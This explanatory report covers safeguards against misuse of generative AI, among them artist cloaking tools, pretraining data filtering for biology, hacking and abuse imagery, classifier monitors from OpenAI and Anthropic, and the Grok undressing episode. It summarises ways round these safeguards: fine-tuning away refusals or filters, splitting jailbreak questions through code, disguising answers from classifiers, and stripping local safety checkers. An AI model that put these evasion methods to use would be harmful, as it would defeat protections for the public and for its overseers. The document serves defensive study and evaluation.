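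The risk that a protection tool leads people to post more is probably smaller for working artists, most of whom have to show their work to get commissions. In the Latvian survey by Januseva and Zarina, two thirds of artists posted their work without any protection. If these artists started using Glaze, they would replace unprotected pictures with protected ones rather than put new pictures at risk. Neither Radiya-Dixit and colleagues nor Hönig and colleagues measured whether people post more because of a tool, so the size of the effect is unknown. Glaze and Nightshade together had been downloaded almost nine million times by June 2025, according to the University of Cambridge.

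Honest warnings would reduce the danger, and the Glaze team gives them. On its Glaze explanation page, the team describes the tool as a stopgap until the law catches up and cites the argument of Radiya-Dixit and colleagues. But on the same page it assures artists that cropping, compressing or adding noise to a picture does not break Glaze. Hönig and colleagues found that one of these simple steps significantly weakened the protection. An artist who reads only the assurance could easily decide to publish work she would otherwise have kept private.

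This disadvantage doesn't mean that the tools should disappear, although the Glaze team takes its critics to be saying so. An artist who would publish anyway loses only some time and a little picture quality by using one. Someone deciding whether to publish at all should assume that the protection will fail.

### When the protector moves last

Moving second sometimes helps the person who wants protection. Suppose a company has already installed a face recogniser at a shop entrance. A visitor can wear make-up or patterned glasses to confuse it, and if one disguise fails, she can try another next week. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that this situation favours the visitor, because the company has to commit to a recogniser first. She loses this advantage if the company keeps the footage, because it can run a better recogniser on it in five years and she cannot change what she wore.

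The operator of a hosted model can respond after seeing what users do. In March 2025, OpenAI released an image model in ChatGPT, and users filled the internet with pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. According to the University of Cambridge, OpenAI then announced safeguards to block some requests for pictures in the styles of living artists. An operator can keep tightening such a filter, but it cannot recall the pictures users have already made.

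A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up this advantage and is then in much the same position as the photographer. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) describes an attempt to build image protection into an open-weight model and make it hard to remove. The paper tests the protection against one removal attack, at one learning rate, on one base model. People who download the weights can try as many other attacks as they like.

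## Removing material from the training data

Data filtering removes selected material, such as a biology article about a virus, before a model is trained. Only the dataset's curator or the model's developer can do it. Filtering is especially attractive for open-weight models because people who download the weights can't switch it off. They can only try to restore the missing knowledge with further training, and the main question about filtering is how much work that takes.

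### A keyword list, then a classifier

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch. Some learned from ordinary data, and others from data without documents on biology that might help someone make a weapon. The filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms on a keyword list, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 biology documents. About 92% of the training documents did not contain enough of these terms to raise suspicion and went straight into the training set.
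2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and estimated how likely each one was to contain dangerous knowledge. Documents above a set threshold stayed out.

The virus article would probably contain several of the listed terms, so the classifier would determine whether to keep it. A newspaper story that mentions a pathogen once would pass without review. The keyword search takes little computation, and the classifier needed only 0.83% as much as training the model.

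The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which contained more instructive and specialised text. The strong filter removed every document that the keyword list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final one. A weaker filter applied the classifier to the flagged documents in the final phase. The classifier cleared almost half of them, so this filter removed 4.96% of the documents in that phase.

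O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about subjects such as virology and bioterrorism. The questions are harmless, but experts chose them as proxies for dangerous knowledge. Scores can mislead, because always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% right. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they hid the options and compared the probabilities that a model assigned to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test. They lost no measurable ability on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

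### Why a missing fact is harder to restore than a refusal is to remove

The main rival to filtering is to train a model on everything and suppress the dangerous knowledge afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with circuit breaking, which fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous text. Let h(x) be the original model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute when it reads a text x, and let h′(x) be the activations after fine-tuning. In simplified form, circuit breaking minimises

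‖h′(r) − h(r)‖ + max(0, cos(h′(f), h(f)))

Here r is harmless text and f is dangerous text. The first term preserves how the model processes harmless text. The second pushes the activations for dangerous text towards a right angle with their original direction, so that later layers can no longer use them. A variant also disturbs the activations during this fine-tuning to bring out remaining knowledge and train against it.

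Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering when people only asked the models questions. It did slightly better on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the options were hidden. But when O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of biology papers, in roughly 10,000 steps, the filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times as long as those with circuit breaking. Suppression methods usually fail within a few hundred steps.

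Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which is unrelated to weapons, also quickly undid circuit breaking but did not affect the filtered models. This result is the best clue to why the two protections differ. A model with circuit breaking, like one trained to refuse, still has the facts in its weights. Both kinds of training add a fairly small change that keeps the model from producing those facts, and almost any further training can disturb that change. An attacker can remove refusals by fine-tuning the model on a few examples of questions being answered. The examples don't have to contain the facts the attacker wants, because the model already has them.

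A model trained on filtered data contains much less for an attacker to uncover. The attacker has to supply the missing facts, in enough different contexts for the model to be able to use them. A hundred training examples can remove a model's refusals across thousands of questions, because refusing is a single learned behavior, but they cannot teach it virology, which consists of thousands of separate facts.

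Filtering is still cheap to undo. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such fine-tuning run takes about ten hours on an Nvidia H200 chip and costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands. They expect the data to be the greater obstacle, since making the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000. A filter is therefore a serious barrier for someone who doesn't know which papers to collect, but a minor one for someone who already has them.

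O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false biology to the training data. This hardly helped, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### When the user supplies the facts

A filtered model can still understand material on the removed subject when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, but models with circuit breaking mostly failed even with it, because circuit breaking impaired their processing of the whole subject. The two methods therefore complement each other, as the table shows.

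| Attack | Filtering | Circuit breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen solved questions in the prompt | Resists partly | Resists better | Resists best |
| Fine-tuning on biology papers | Resists longest | Soon fails | About the same as filtering |
| The relevant abstract in the prompt | Fails | Resists | Resists |
| Fine-tuning, then the abstract in the prompt | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The last row matters most for open-weight models, because a person who downloads the weights can both remove the circuit breaking by fine-tuning and supply the facts with the abstract.

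O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper may not need the model much, since they could read the paper themselves. That is true of a trained biologist, but a novice might not understand the paper, and a capable model could explain it, relate it to other papers and answer follow-up questions. A model that searches the web on its own could also find the paper for the novice. Filtering therefore offers the least protection when the dangerous material is public and the model is good at using what it reads.

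The same weakness can be useful to the operator of a hosted model. The operator could train the model without the virus literature and let only approved researchers connect the model to a database of that literature. Those researchers would get informed answers without the same information becoming available to other users through the model.

Filtering also seems to work much better for facts than for behaviour. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and found that, even after safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with anything, from almost any text, whereas precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents that a filter can find.

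### Removing words instead of documents

A model can learn from even a small amount of material left in the training data after filtering. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from English pages that occasionally quoted a French phrase. Filtering by whole document either leaves such fragments in or removes a lot of good text along with them.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show any dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. They changed the usual pretraining error to

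L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ)

where p(xₜ) is the probability that the model gave to the correct token xₜ, and mₜ is 0 for tokens that a classifier marks as medical and 1 for all others. The model reads the medical words but gets no training in predicting them. In a stricter version, they also replaced the words with a placeholder, so the model never saw them at all.

The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. With the stricter version, the largest model predicted medical text only about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about a thirtieth of the computation. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one produced the false statement "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Both kinds of filtering had a larger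 effect on larger models, which is encouraging because the models that worry people most are far larger than these.

Rathi and Radford also measured how much fine-tuning it took to restore the lost ability. In the largest models, undoing the stricter token filter took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, a method that, like circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's activations. Undoing the document filter took only 1.5 times as many, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found for their filter. The two studies used different rival methods and tests, but the difference in subject probably matters too. Detailed virology is mostly in specialist papers, whereas medical remarks also turn up in recipes, novels and local news, where a document filter will miss many of them.

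Rathi and Radford found that a model trained with the stricter token filter can still learn to refuse questions about the filtered subject. After the same refusal training, this model declined health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions. The model with document filtering declined ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learns to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't, which is an easy distinction. The filtered models had difficulty with the finer distinction between neurology and infectious disease, so a developer could not easily have such a model discuss one and refuse the other.

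### Viral proteins

Some biological models learn from proteins, which are chains of amino acids that biologists write as strings of letters. A protein language model learns to fill in letters hidden during training, and can then predict how a mutation will affect a protein, which is close to the subject of our virus article. Developers usually release these models with open weights and have preferred to safeguard them by filtering the training data. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and the training data for the open version of ESM3, a protein model, excludes many viral proteins.

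Maiwald and colleagues tested how well this works by training models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. In models with 35 million parameters or more, the filter made predictions worse for viral proteins and left those for other proteins almost unaffected. They also compared the predicted effects of mutations with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way.

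The effect was also uneven. Most of it came from the retroviruses, the family that includes HIV and that the unfiltered models predicted best. Performance on mutations in the influenza family hardly changed. A filter can only remove an ability the model would otherwise have had, so a large average effect is weak evidence that the filter covers the viruses that matter most for safety.

Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost capability. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. Smaller models cost less to restore, so cost might become an obstacle for much larger ones. The data was easy to obtain because most viral protein sequences are in public databases.

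Maiwald and colleagues also fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter allows. The model's correlation for viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model before that fine-tuning. The unfiltered model improved even more with the same fine-tuning and stayed well ahead. Still, someone can recover part of a filtered ability without any of the filtered data.

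### Hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot filtered the training data for a far larger and more capable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing its weights in November 2026. During development, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at hacking, although the company had not deliberately taught it to. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced this to security-related text in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding material. It aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026).

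Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained without this filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the predecessor, K3, had solved 33.3%. The unfiltered version therefore gained 57 percentage points over K3, and filtering removed about a sixth of that gain.

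Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. That may matter to a defender who has to respond to every successful attack. But the released model is still much better at hacking than the one it replaced, and an attacker can try more than three times.

### Why the results differ so much

Filtering left O'Brien and colleagues' models scoring no better than chance on some tests, but lowered Kimi's score by less than ten points. Model size is unlikely to explain the difference, because filtering had more effect on larger models in experiments by Rathi and Radford and by Maiwald and colleagues. However, neither group tested a model close to Kimi's size of nearly 3 trillion parameters.

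The timing of the filtering is a better explanation. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data throughout training. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3, which had already finished pretraining, and filtered only the data used after that. Any knowledge of hacking that K3 had acquired from the web was still in the weights.

The two abilities also draw on different kinds of knowledge. Someone who has never read about a particular virus can't work out its properties from general knowledge of biology. Writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, relies mostly on things that every good programmer learns, such as how programs use memory and how to find out why one crashes. Moonshot kept all of that in the training data because customers want a model that can code. The test also gave the model the source code and a hint, much like the test in which O'Brien and colleagues put the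 abstract in the prompt.

To find out how much each of these factors contributes, a developer would have to pretrain a large coding model without any security material, which would be very expensive. The model would most likely know fewer tricks but still be able to discover many of the others.

Researchers' conclusions about the durability of filtering differ more than their measurements. O'Brien and colleagues describe filtering as tamper-resistant, while Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it is not durable, yet in both cases an attacker with the right data would pay less than $100 for computing. O'Brien and colleagues compare filtering with other protections, and it is clearly better. Maiwald and colleagues compare the cost with what an attacker could afford, which is the more important comparison for a developer deciding whether to release weights.

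### Abuse images in LAION-5B

Image datasets raise a more basic problem, because some of the material is illegal to possess. In December 2023, Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* reported child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, the largest LAION dataset, which supplied training data for Stable Diffusion. Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, checked the dataset against records of known abuse images and then searched for pictures similar to the matches. Outside organisations verified many of these similar pictures as abuse material. The investigation identified 1,008 links to such material.

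LAION withdrew the dataset at once and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. Two child-protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, supplied 16.2 million hashes of known material. A hash is a short code computed from a file or a web address. LAION (2024) compared hashes to find the links without anyone opening the images. It removed 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008, and believes most of the others no longer worked.

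A list like this contains only images that someone has already found and reported. The hashes that LAION used also change completely if anyone crops or recompresses a picture. To catch what the list missed, LAION removed every pair whose text contained suspicious keywords and whose image an automatic classifier scored above 0.95 for likelihood of being unsafe. This removed 65 million pairs, about 29,000 for every link on the list. A stricter version of the dataset uses a threshold of 0.45 and leaves out 176 million pairs, 3% of the total.

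LAION had also filtered the original dataset, but illegal links still got through. It concluded that filters alone are not reliable enough, and recommends that anyone who collects images from the web work with organisations that keep hash lists. Developers who still have the old dataset can compare it with the new one and delete the links that the new one lacks. The comparison doesn't reveal which links are illegal, because the missing links include millions of harmless ones. Deleting links does not change models already trained on the images.

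### Combining permitted concepts

Image generators are useful because they can combine things that never appeared together in their training data, as DreamBooth does when it puts a particular dog in a new scene. A model may therefore be able to produce a forbidden kind of image without training on examples of it, if it has learned the parts separately from permitted pictures. Removing every abuse image would not rule this out for a model trained on both adult pornography and ordinary family photographs.

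To prevent the combination, a developer has to remove one of its parts. Stability AI tried removing sexual content from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, released in 2022. It used LAION's classifier with a threshold of 0.1, far stricter than the one used for either version of Re-LAION-5B. Many users disliked the result and stayed with earlier versions. According to Thiel, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still the most popular model for explicit images at the end of 2023. Filtering a new model's training data doesn't help much while people can still download an older, unfiltered model.

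The other option is to remove all pictures of children. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), led by Ana-Maria Cretu of the German research centre CISPA, tests this approach. CISPA reports in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* that the protection is limited and that people can circumvent it.

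If a dataset contains 30 million pictures of children and a detector finds 99% of them, the remaining 300,000 are more than enough for a model to learn from, given how few DreamBooth needs. Even a perfect filter would protect an open-weight model only until someone fine-tuned it on ordinary photographs of children, which are easy to find. The filtered model would also be unable to illustrate a children's book. Removing sexual content is the better choice for most developers, because fewer legitimate users need it.

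### Mistakes, lost knowledge and the cost of changing a filter

Every filter removes some harmless material and misses some harmful material. Lowering the classifier's threshold catches more harmful material but also discards more harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can be effective if the threshold is low enough and the developer has enough computing power for pretraining. Outsiders usually can't judge whether a company has balanced the two kinds of error sensibly. O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but none said precisely what or how much they removed, or how they checked the result. Moonshot's comparison of Kimi with and without the removal is an exception.

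Reports that filtering does not reduce general ability also need careful reading. O'Brien and colleagues tested school and college biology but excluded virology because it overlapped too much with the knowledge they were trying to remove. This is reasonable for measuring side effects, but it does not show the effect on the people filtering could affect most. A vaccine designer needs to predict the effects of mutations as much as an attacker does, and filtering a protein model's training data takes that ability away from both.

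A developer who wants to filter out more material has to train the model again. For the models in *Deep Ignorance*, that means another 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used when they attacked their own filter. Loosening a filter takes much less training, because the developer can continue training the existing model with the material it had left out. Stability AI did this with Stable Diffusion 2.1, raising the filter's threshold from 0.1 to 0.98 for the last part of the training. Developers therefore have reason to filter too much at first, since they can restore material within days but may need months to remove it.

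Moonshot avoided most of this expense by filtering only the data used in the later stages of training, but the result was modest. Maiwald and colleagues describe another approach, in which the developer confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the network during pretraining and deletes that part before release. One training run produces two models, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. The developer still has to decide before training which knowledge to confine.

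## Controls at the point of use and inside released models

A developer who filters training data has to predict what people will ask of the model months later. The operator of a hosted model sees each request as it arrives and can refuse it, change how the model carries it out, withhold the result or close the user's account. These controls don't work on a downloaded model, so some researchers have tried to build protections into the weights, so that even a private copy fails on protected pictures.

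### Checking requests, uploads and results

Suppose a stranger uploads the photographer's portrait to ChatGPT and asks to see the sitter undressed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes several checks. A language model first checks the request and refuses it if it breaks the rules. A second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's content rules, then examines the upload alone and together with the request. The combination matters because a portrait is harmless by itself, and a request to change someone's clothes usually is too. If an image is generated, the second model checks it before the user sees it. For biological risks, OpenAI also reviews conversations afterwards and suspends some accounts that show a pattern of misuse.

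OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports a test of two checks, one on prompts and one on generated images. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and generated 3,112 images from them, of which 685 broke its rules. The prompt check would have caught 77.2% of the 685, the image check 87.3%, and the two together 96.1%. Together they missed 3.9%, compared with the 2.9% expected if their misses were unrelated. A request that gets past one check is therefore only slightly more likely than usual to get past the other, which is a good reason to run both.

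The same model has a "thinking" mode, trained to turn a forbidden request into a permitted picture. In this mode, 6.7% of the pictures broke the rules, compared with 22% in the standard mode. The checks caught 87.5% of these violations, a smaller share than in the standard mode, perhaps because the remaining violations were less obvious. In both modes, a little under 1% of attempts produced a forbidden picture that would have reached the user.

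On a similar test, the two versions of Images 2.5 failed 1.09% and 1.41% of the time, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. OpenAI notes that these differences are too small to rule out chance. When the prompts asked for sexual content, the better version showed a forbidden picture in 0.52% of cases, and the checks blocked 89.1%.

These rates come from deliberate attempts to break the rules, so they are a poor guide to ordinary use. But a small failure rate matters for a service whose users make 4 billion pictures a week. If, to use an invented figure, one request in 10,000 were a serious attempt to get a forbidden picture, a 1.09% failure rate would let through about 4,400 such pictures a week.

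### Steering the picture while it forms

An operator can also influence the denoising itself. Safe Latent Diffusion, one of the steering methods that Shi and colleagues list, runs the denoiser three times at each step: with no prompt, with the user's prompt, and with a description of unwanted content, such as nudity. Call the three estimates ε₀, εₚ and εᵤ. In simplified form, the software then uses

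ε₀ + g[(εₚ − ε₀) − m(εᵤ − ε₀)]

The number g sets how strongly the prompt steers the picture, and m sets how strongly the software pushes the picture away from the unwanted content. Setting m to zero gives ordinary generation, which usually needs only two model runs per step. Otherwise, each step needs a third run, which increases the computation for denoising by about 50%.

When an innocent prompt would otherwise drift towards nudity, steering lets the model return an acceptable picture, whereas a filter would return nothing. Steering depends on how well the operator describes the unwanted content, and a large m can distort permitted pictures.

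Other methods rewrite the prompt before generation starts. Shi and colleagues consider these easy to add to an existing service but limited, because prompts are ambiguous and users can rephrase them.

### Anthropic's classifiers for weapons questions

Text services use similar checks. If someone pastes the virus article into a chat with Claude and asks how to make the virus more infectious, Anthropic's classifiers check for signs that the conversation would help someone make a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic trained the first version on examples that a model generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. According to *Exstill* (2026), this version reduced the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

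*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around that version of the classifiers, which checked questions and answers separately. An attacker could scatter the parts of a question through a piece of computer code and ask Claude to put them together. The attacker could also have Claude disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that it looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the question. Such attacks also make the model less capable. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

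The researchers therefore trained a classifier to read the answer in the context of the question. This needed 50% more computation than the previous system, so they added a cheaper first stage, called a probe, which estimates the probability of harm at each token t as

p = σ(w·ψₜ + b)

ψₜ contains the activations that Claude has computed for its answer, w and b are learned numbers, and σ converts the result into a value between 0 and 1. Because the activations already exist, the probe adds almost no computation. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, the probe would need about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion. The software averages the scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single alarming word does not stop an answer.

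When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the conversation, and the software combines the two scores. The classifier examined about 5.5% of traffic. The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A serious jailbreak is one that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computing cost, with the previous system as 100 | Serious jailbreaks found per million attempts | Real queries refused |
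|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the last system adds about 1% to computation. Its refusal rate of one query in 2,000 comes from real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the month ending 1 January 2026. Some of the flagged queries may have been dangerous, so the rate for harmless ones is probably lower.

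Anthropic compares this with a refusal rate of 0.38% for its first classifiers. The improvement is smaller against the previous system in the table, which refused 0.073% of queries, and the two intermediate systems refused fewer than the final one. The probe's main benefit is that it uses less compute. An average over all users also doesn't show how often a virologist gets a refusal. On harmless scientific requests, the probe raised more false alarms than the separate classifiers.

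The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker than the table suggests. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious jailbreak. At the rate of the system in the row above, they would have found between one and two, so the test can't show that the final system is safer. None of their attacks got detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the bounty programme did find attacks that achieved this on the two-stage system without the probe, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

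*Exstill* points out that the stronger classifier in a two-stage system examines only the traffic that the first-stage probe, which uses less compute, flags. An attacker who can keep the probe's score low therefore avoids the stronger classifier.

### Changing the rules within hours

An ordinary classifier is trained on thousands of labelled examples and is never given the written rules, so an operator who changes the rules has to relabel examples and retrain it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a language model that instead takes the current rules and a piece of content as input and reasons about whether the content breaks them. The operator can change what the service blocks by editing a document, which takes "hours, not weeks", according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

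OpenAI uses an internal version, Safety Reasoner, to check pictures and Sora 2 videos step by step during generation. The company often launches a model with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns what users do. If people discover that asking for a "medical illustration" gets them nude pictures of real women, the operator can add a sentence about this to the rules the same day, and the new rule applies to every later request.

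This flexibility takes a lot of computation. In some launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of its total computation on safety reasoning. To save time and money, it uses small classifiers to choose what the reasoning model examines, and sometimes lets that model finish its check after the user has received a response. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can also be more accurate than the reasoning model. When OpenAI tested whether models could apply several sets of rules correctly at once, the larger public version succeeded only 46.3% of the time. Rules that can be changed quickly are therefore most useful against a new trick, before the operator has enough examples to train a dedicated classifier.

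### Grok and the operator's choices

An operator may also choose not to block a harmful use. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is available on Musk's social network X and in its own app. On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter photographs of real people with Grok, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users asked Grok to undress the people in the photographs, put them in bikinis and place them in sexual poses.

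The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made between that day and 9 January. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including 23,000 of children (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). The New York Times (2026) made a more conservative estimate of 1.8 million, which covered only women. The figure for children implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so it could easily be off by a fifth in either direction, though the scale is not in doubt.

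X at first put the responsibility on users. At the start of January, its safety account warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 9 January, Grok's image generation and editing became available only to paying subscribers (Nolan, 2026). This meant fewer people could misuse the feature and made them easier to trace, but it didn't limit what subscribers could ask for.

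On 14 January, X announced "technological measures" to stop Grok's account on the network from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the measures applied to all users, including subscribers. The measures came 16 days after the feature appeared. X could have checked requests from the first day, since OpenAI had used classifiers on prompts and pictures since it launched image generation with GPT-4o in 2025. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, describes the restrictions as a response to a global backlash.

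The restrictions were also incomplete. X blocked such edits in countries where they are illegal, including the United Kingdom. But TechSpot cites a report by The Verge that people there could still undress pictures of real women through X's apps and websites. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app also still allowed this. An operator that offers one model through several products has to put the same checks on each.

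Outsiders could pressure the company but could not change the filter themselves. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States started investigations, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, was still publishing updates on its investigation in October 2026. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks whether Europe needs more rules for such cases or should enforce its existing ones.

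### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

The software released with Stable Diffusion in August 2022 included a safety checker. After the model made a picture, a separate network converted it into a list of numbers, which the checker compared with stored lists representing sexual concepts. If the picture's list was too similar to any of them, the software withheld the picture and typically showed a black square instead.

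This was a check on outputs, like the last of OpenAI's checks, but it ran on the user's own computer. Users could remove it by changing a line or two of code. The checker didn't change the model's weights or its ability to make the picture. The developers had no record of who had removed it and no accounts to close. They could publish a better checker, but only people who wanted it would install it.

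A leak can have the same effect as a release, because the owner may lose control over what others do with the material once it circulates. The controls of a hosted service therefore also depend on the operator keeping its weights secret. Shi and colleagues mention NovelAI, a company selling image generation that reported a breach involving its private software and source code.

Open-weight models can still have good filters when a responsible company runs them as a service. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard with open weights partly so that other companies could check content against their own rules.

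### Training a model to fail on protected pictures

Since a user can delete a separate filter, a developer may prefer to put the protection in the model's weights. *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, by Jihye Kang, Jiwon Park and Namhyuk Ahn, describes a protection that image owners and developers apply together. The owner adds a faint perturbation to a picture, and the developer trains the model to produce a useless pattern whenever it processes a picture with that kind of perturbation. Like refusal training, the developer's part is applied during training but takes effect only when someone uses the model.

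Kang and colleagues propose four requirements:

- Protection effectiveness: the model should fail to edit or imitate protected pictures, and tests should measure this on the actual misuse.
- Clean fidelity: the model should work as before on unprotected pictures.
- Compatibility: the model should recognise the protection tools people already use, so that they don't have to treat their published pictures again.
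- Tamper resistance: the protection should survive attempts to remove it by changing the weights.

Two earlier methods meet some of these requirements. GuardDoor fine-tunes a model's encoder and decoder so that protected images turn into a chosen pattern. APDM changes a diffusion model so that people cannot fine-tune it to imitate particular subjects. The developer must know in advance whom to protect.

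Kang and colleagues build on GuardDoor's approach and concentrate on tamper resistance. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and treated pictures with Mist, changing each colour value by at most 2 levels out of 255, an eighth of PhotoGuard's limit. The perturbation can be this faint because it only has to trigger a response that the model has already learned. If x is a picture, x̃ its protected version and T a high-contrast pattern, the basic training, called alignment, minimises

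L = L_prot(x̃, T) + L_fid(x)

The first term is small when the model turns the protected picture into T, and the second is small when the model reproduces the unprotected picture as the original model would.

An attacker can undo this protection by repeating the developer's training with the original picture in place of the pattern. The attacker needs the model's weights, the public protection tool and some pictures of any kind, which can be run through the tool to make pairs of original and protected pictures. Kang and colleagues removed the protection this way with one pass through 73 paintings by Monet.

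The researchers simulated the attack during training so that the protection would resist it. The developer's software alters a copy of the current weights as an attacker would, then adjusts the original weights so that the protection survives the alteration. Simulating only three to five steps did not help, because a real attack moves the weights much further. In each round, the researchers therefore ran one simulated attack through the whole training set, recorded how far it had moved the weights, and started the short simulations from there.

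The table shows the results on 100 other paintings. The protection score is the LPIPS difference between an edit of the protected picture and the same edit of the original, so a higher score means more disruption. Fidelity measures how closely the model's copies of unprotected pictures match those of the original model.

| Model | Protection before the attack | Protection after 20 passes | Fidelity |
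|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.225 | – | – |
| Simple alignment | 0.751 | 0.118 | 30.9 dB |
| With short simulated attacks | 0.764 | 0.107 | 29.8 dB |
| With long simulated attacks | 0.743 | 0.622 | 25.7 dB |

The long simulations preserved most of the protection. The attack also reduced the fidelity of the attacker's copy of the model to 21.3 dB. But fidelity had already fallen from 30.9 to 25.7 dB before any attack, which on this logarithmic scale means the average squared error more than tripled. This loss affects everyone who uses the model, including people who only edit their own holiday pictures, and a developer who competes on picture quality has little reason to accept it.

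Kang and colleagues call their result "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security" and acknowledge that their test was narrow. The attack changed only the encoder, although the defence also changed part of the decoder, and they did not design an attack specifically against the defence. In a second training run, the score after the attack was 0.495 instead of 0.622. One of the 100 pictures never received any protection. They tested only Mist, so compatibility with other tools is unknown, and they did not test whether an attacker could remove the perturbation from a picture before giving it to the model.

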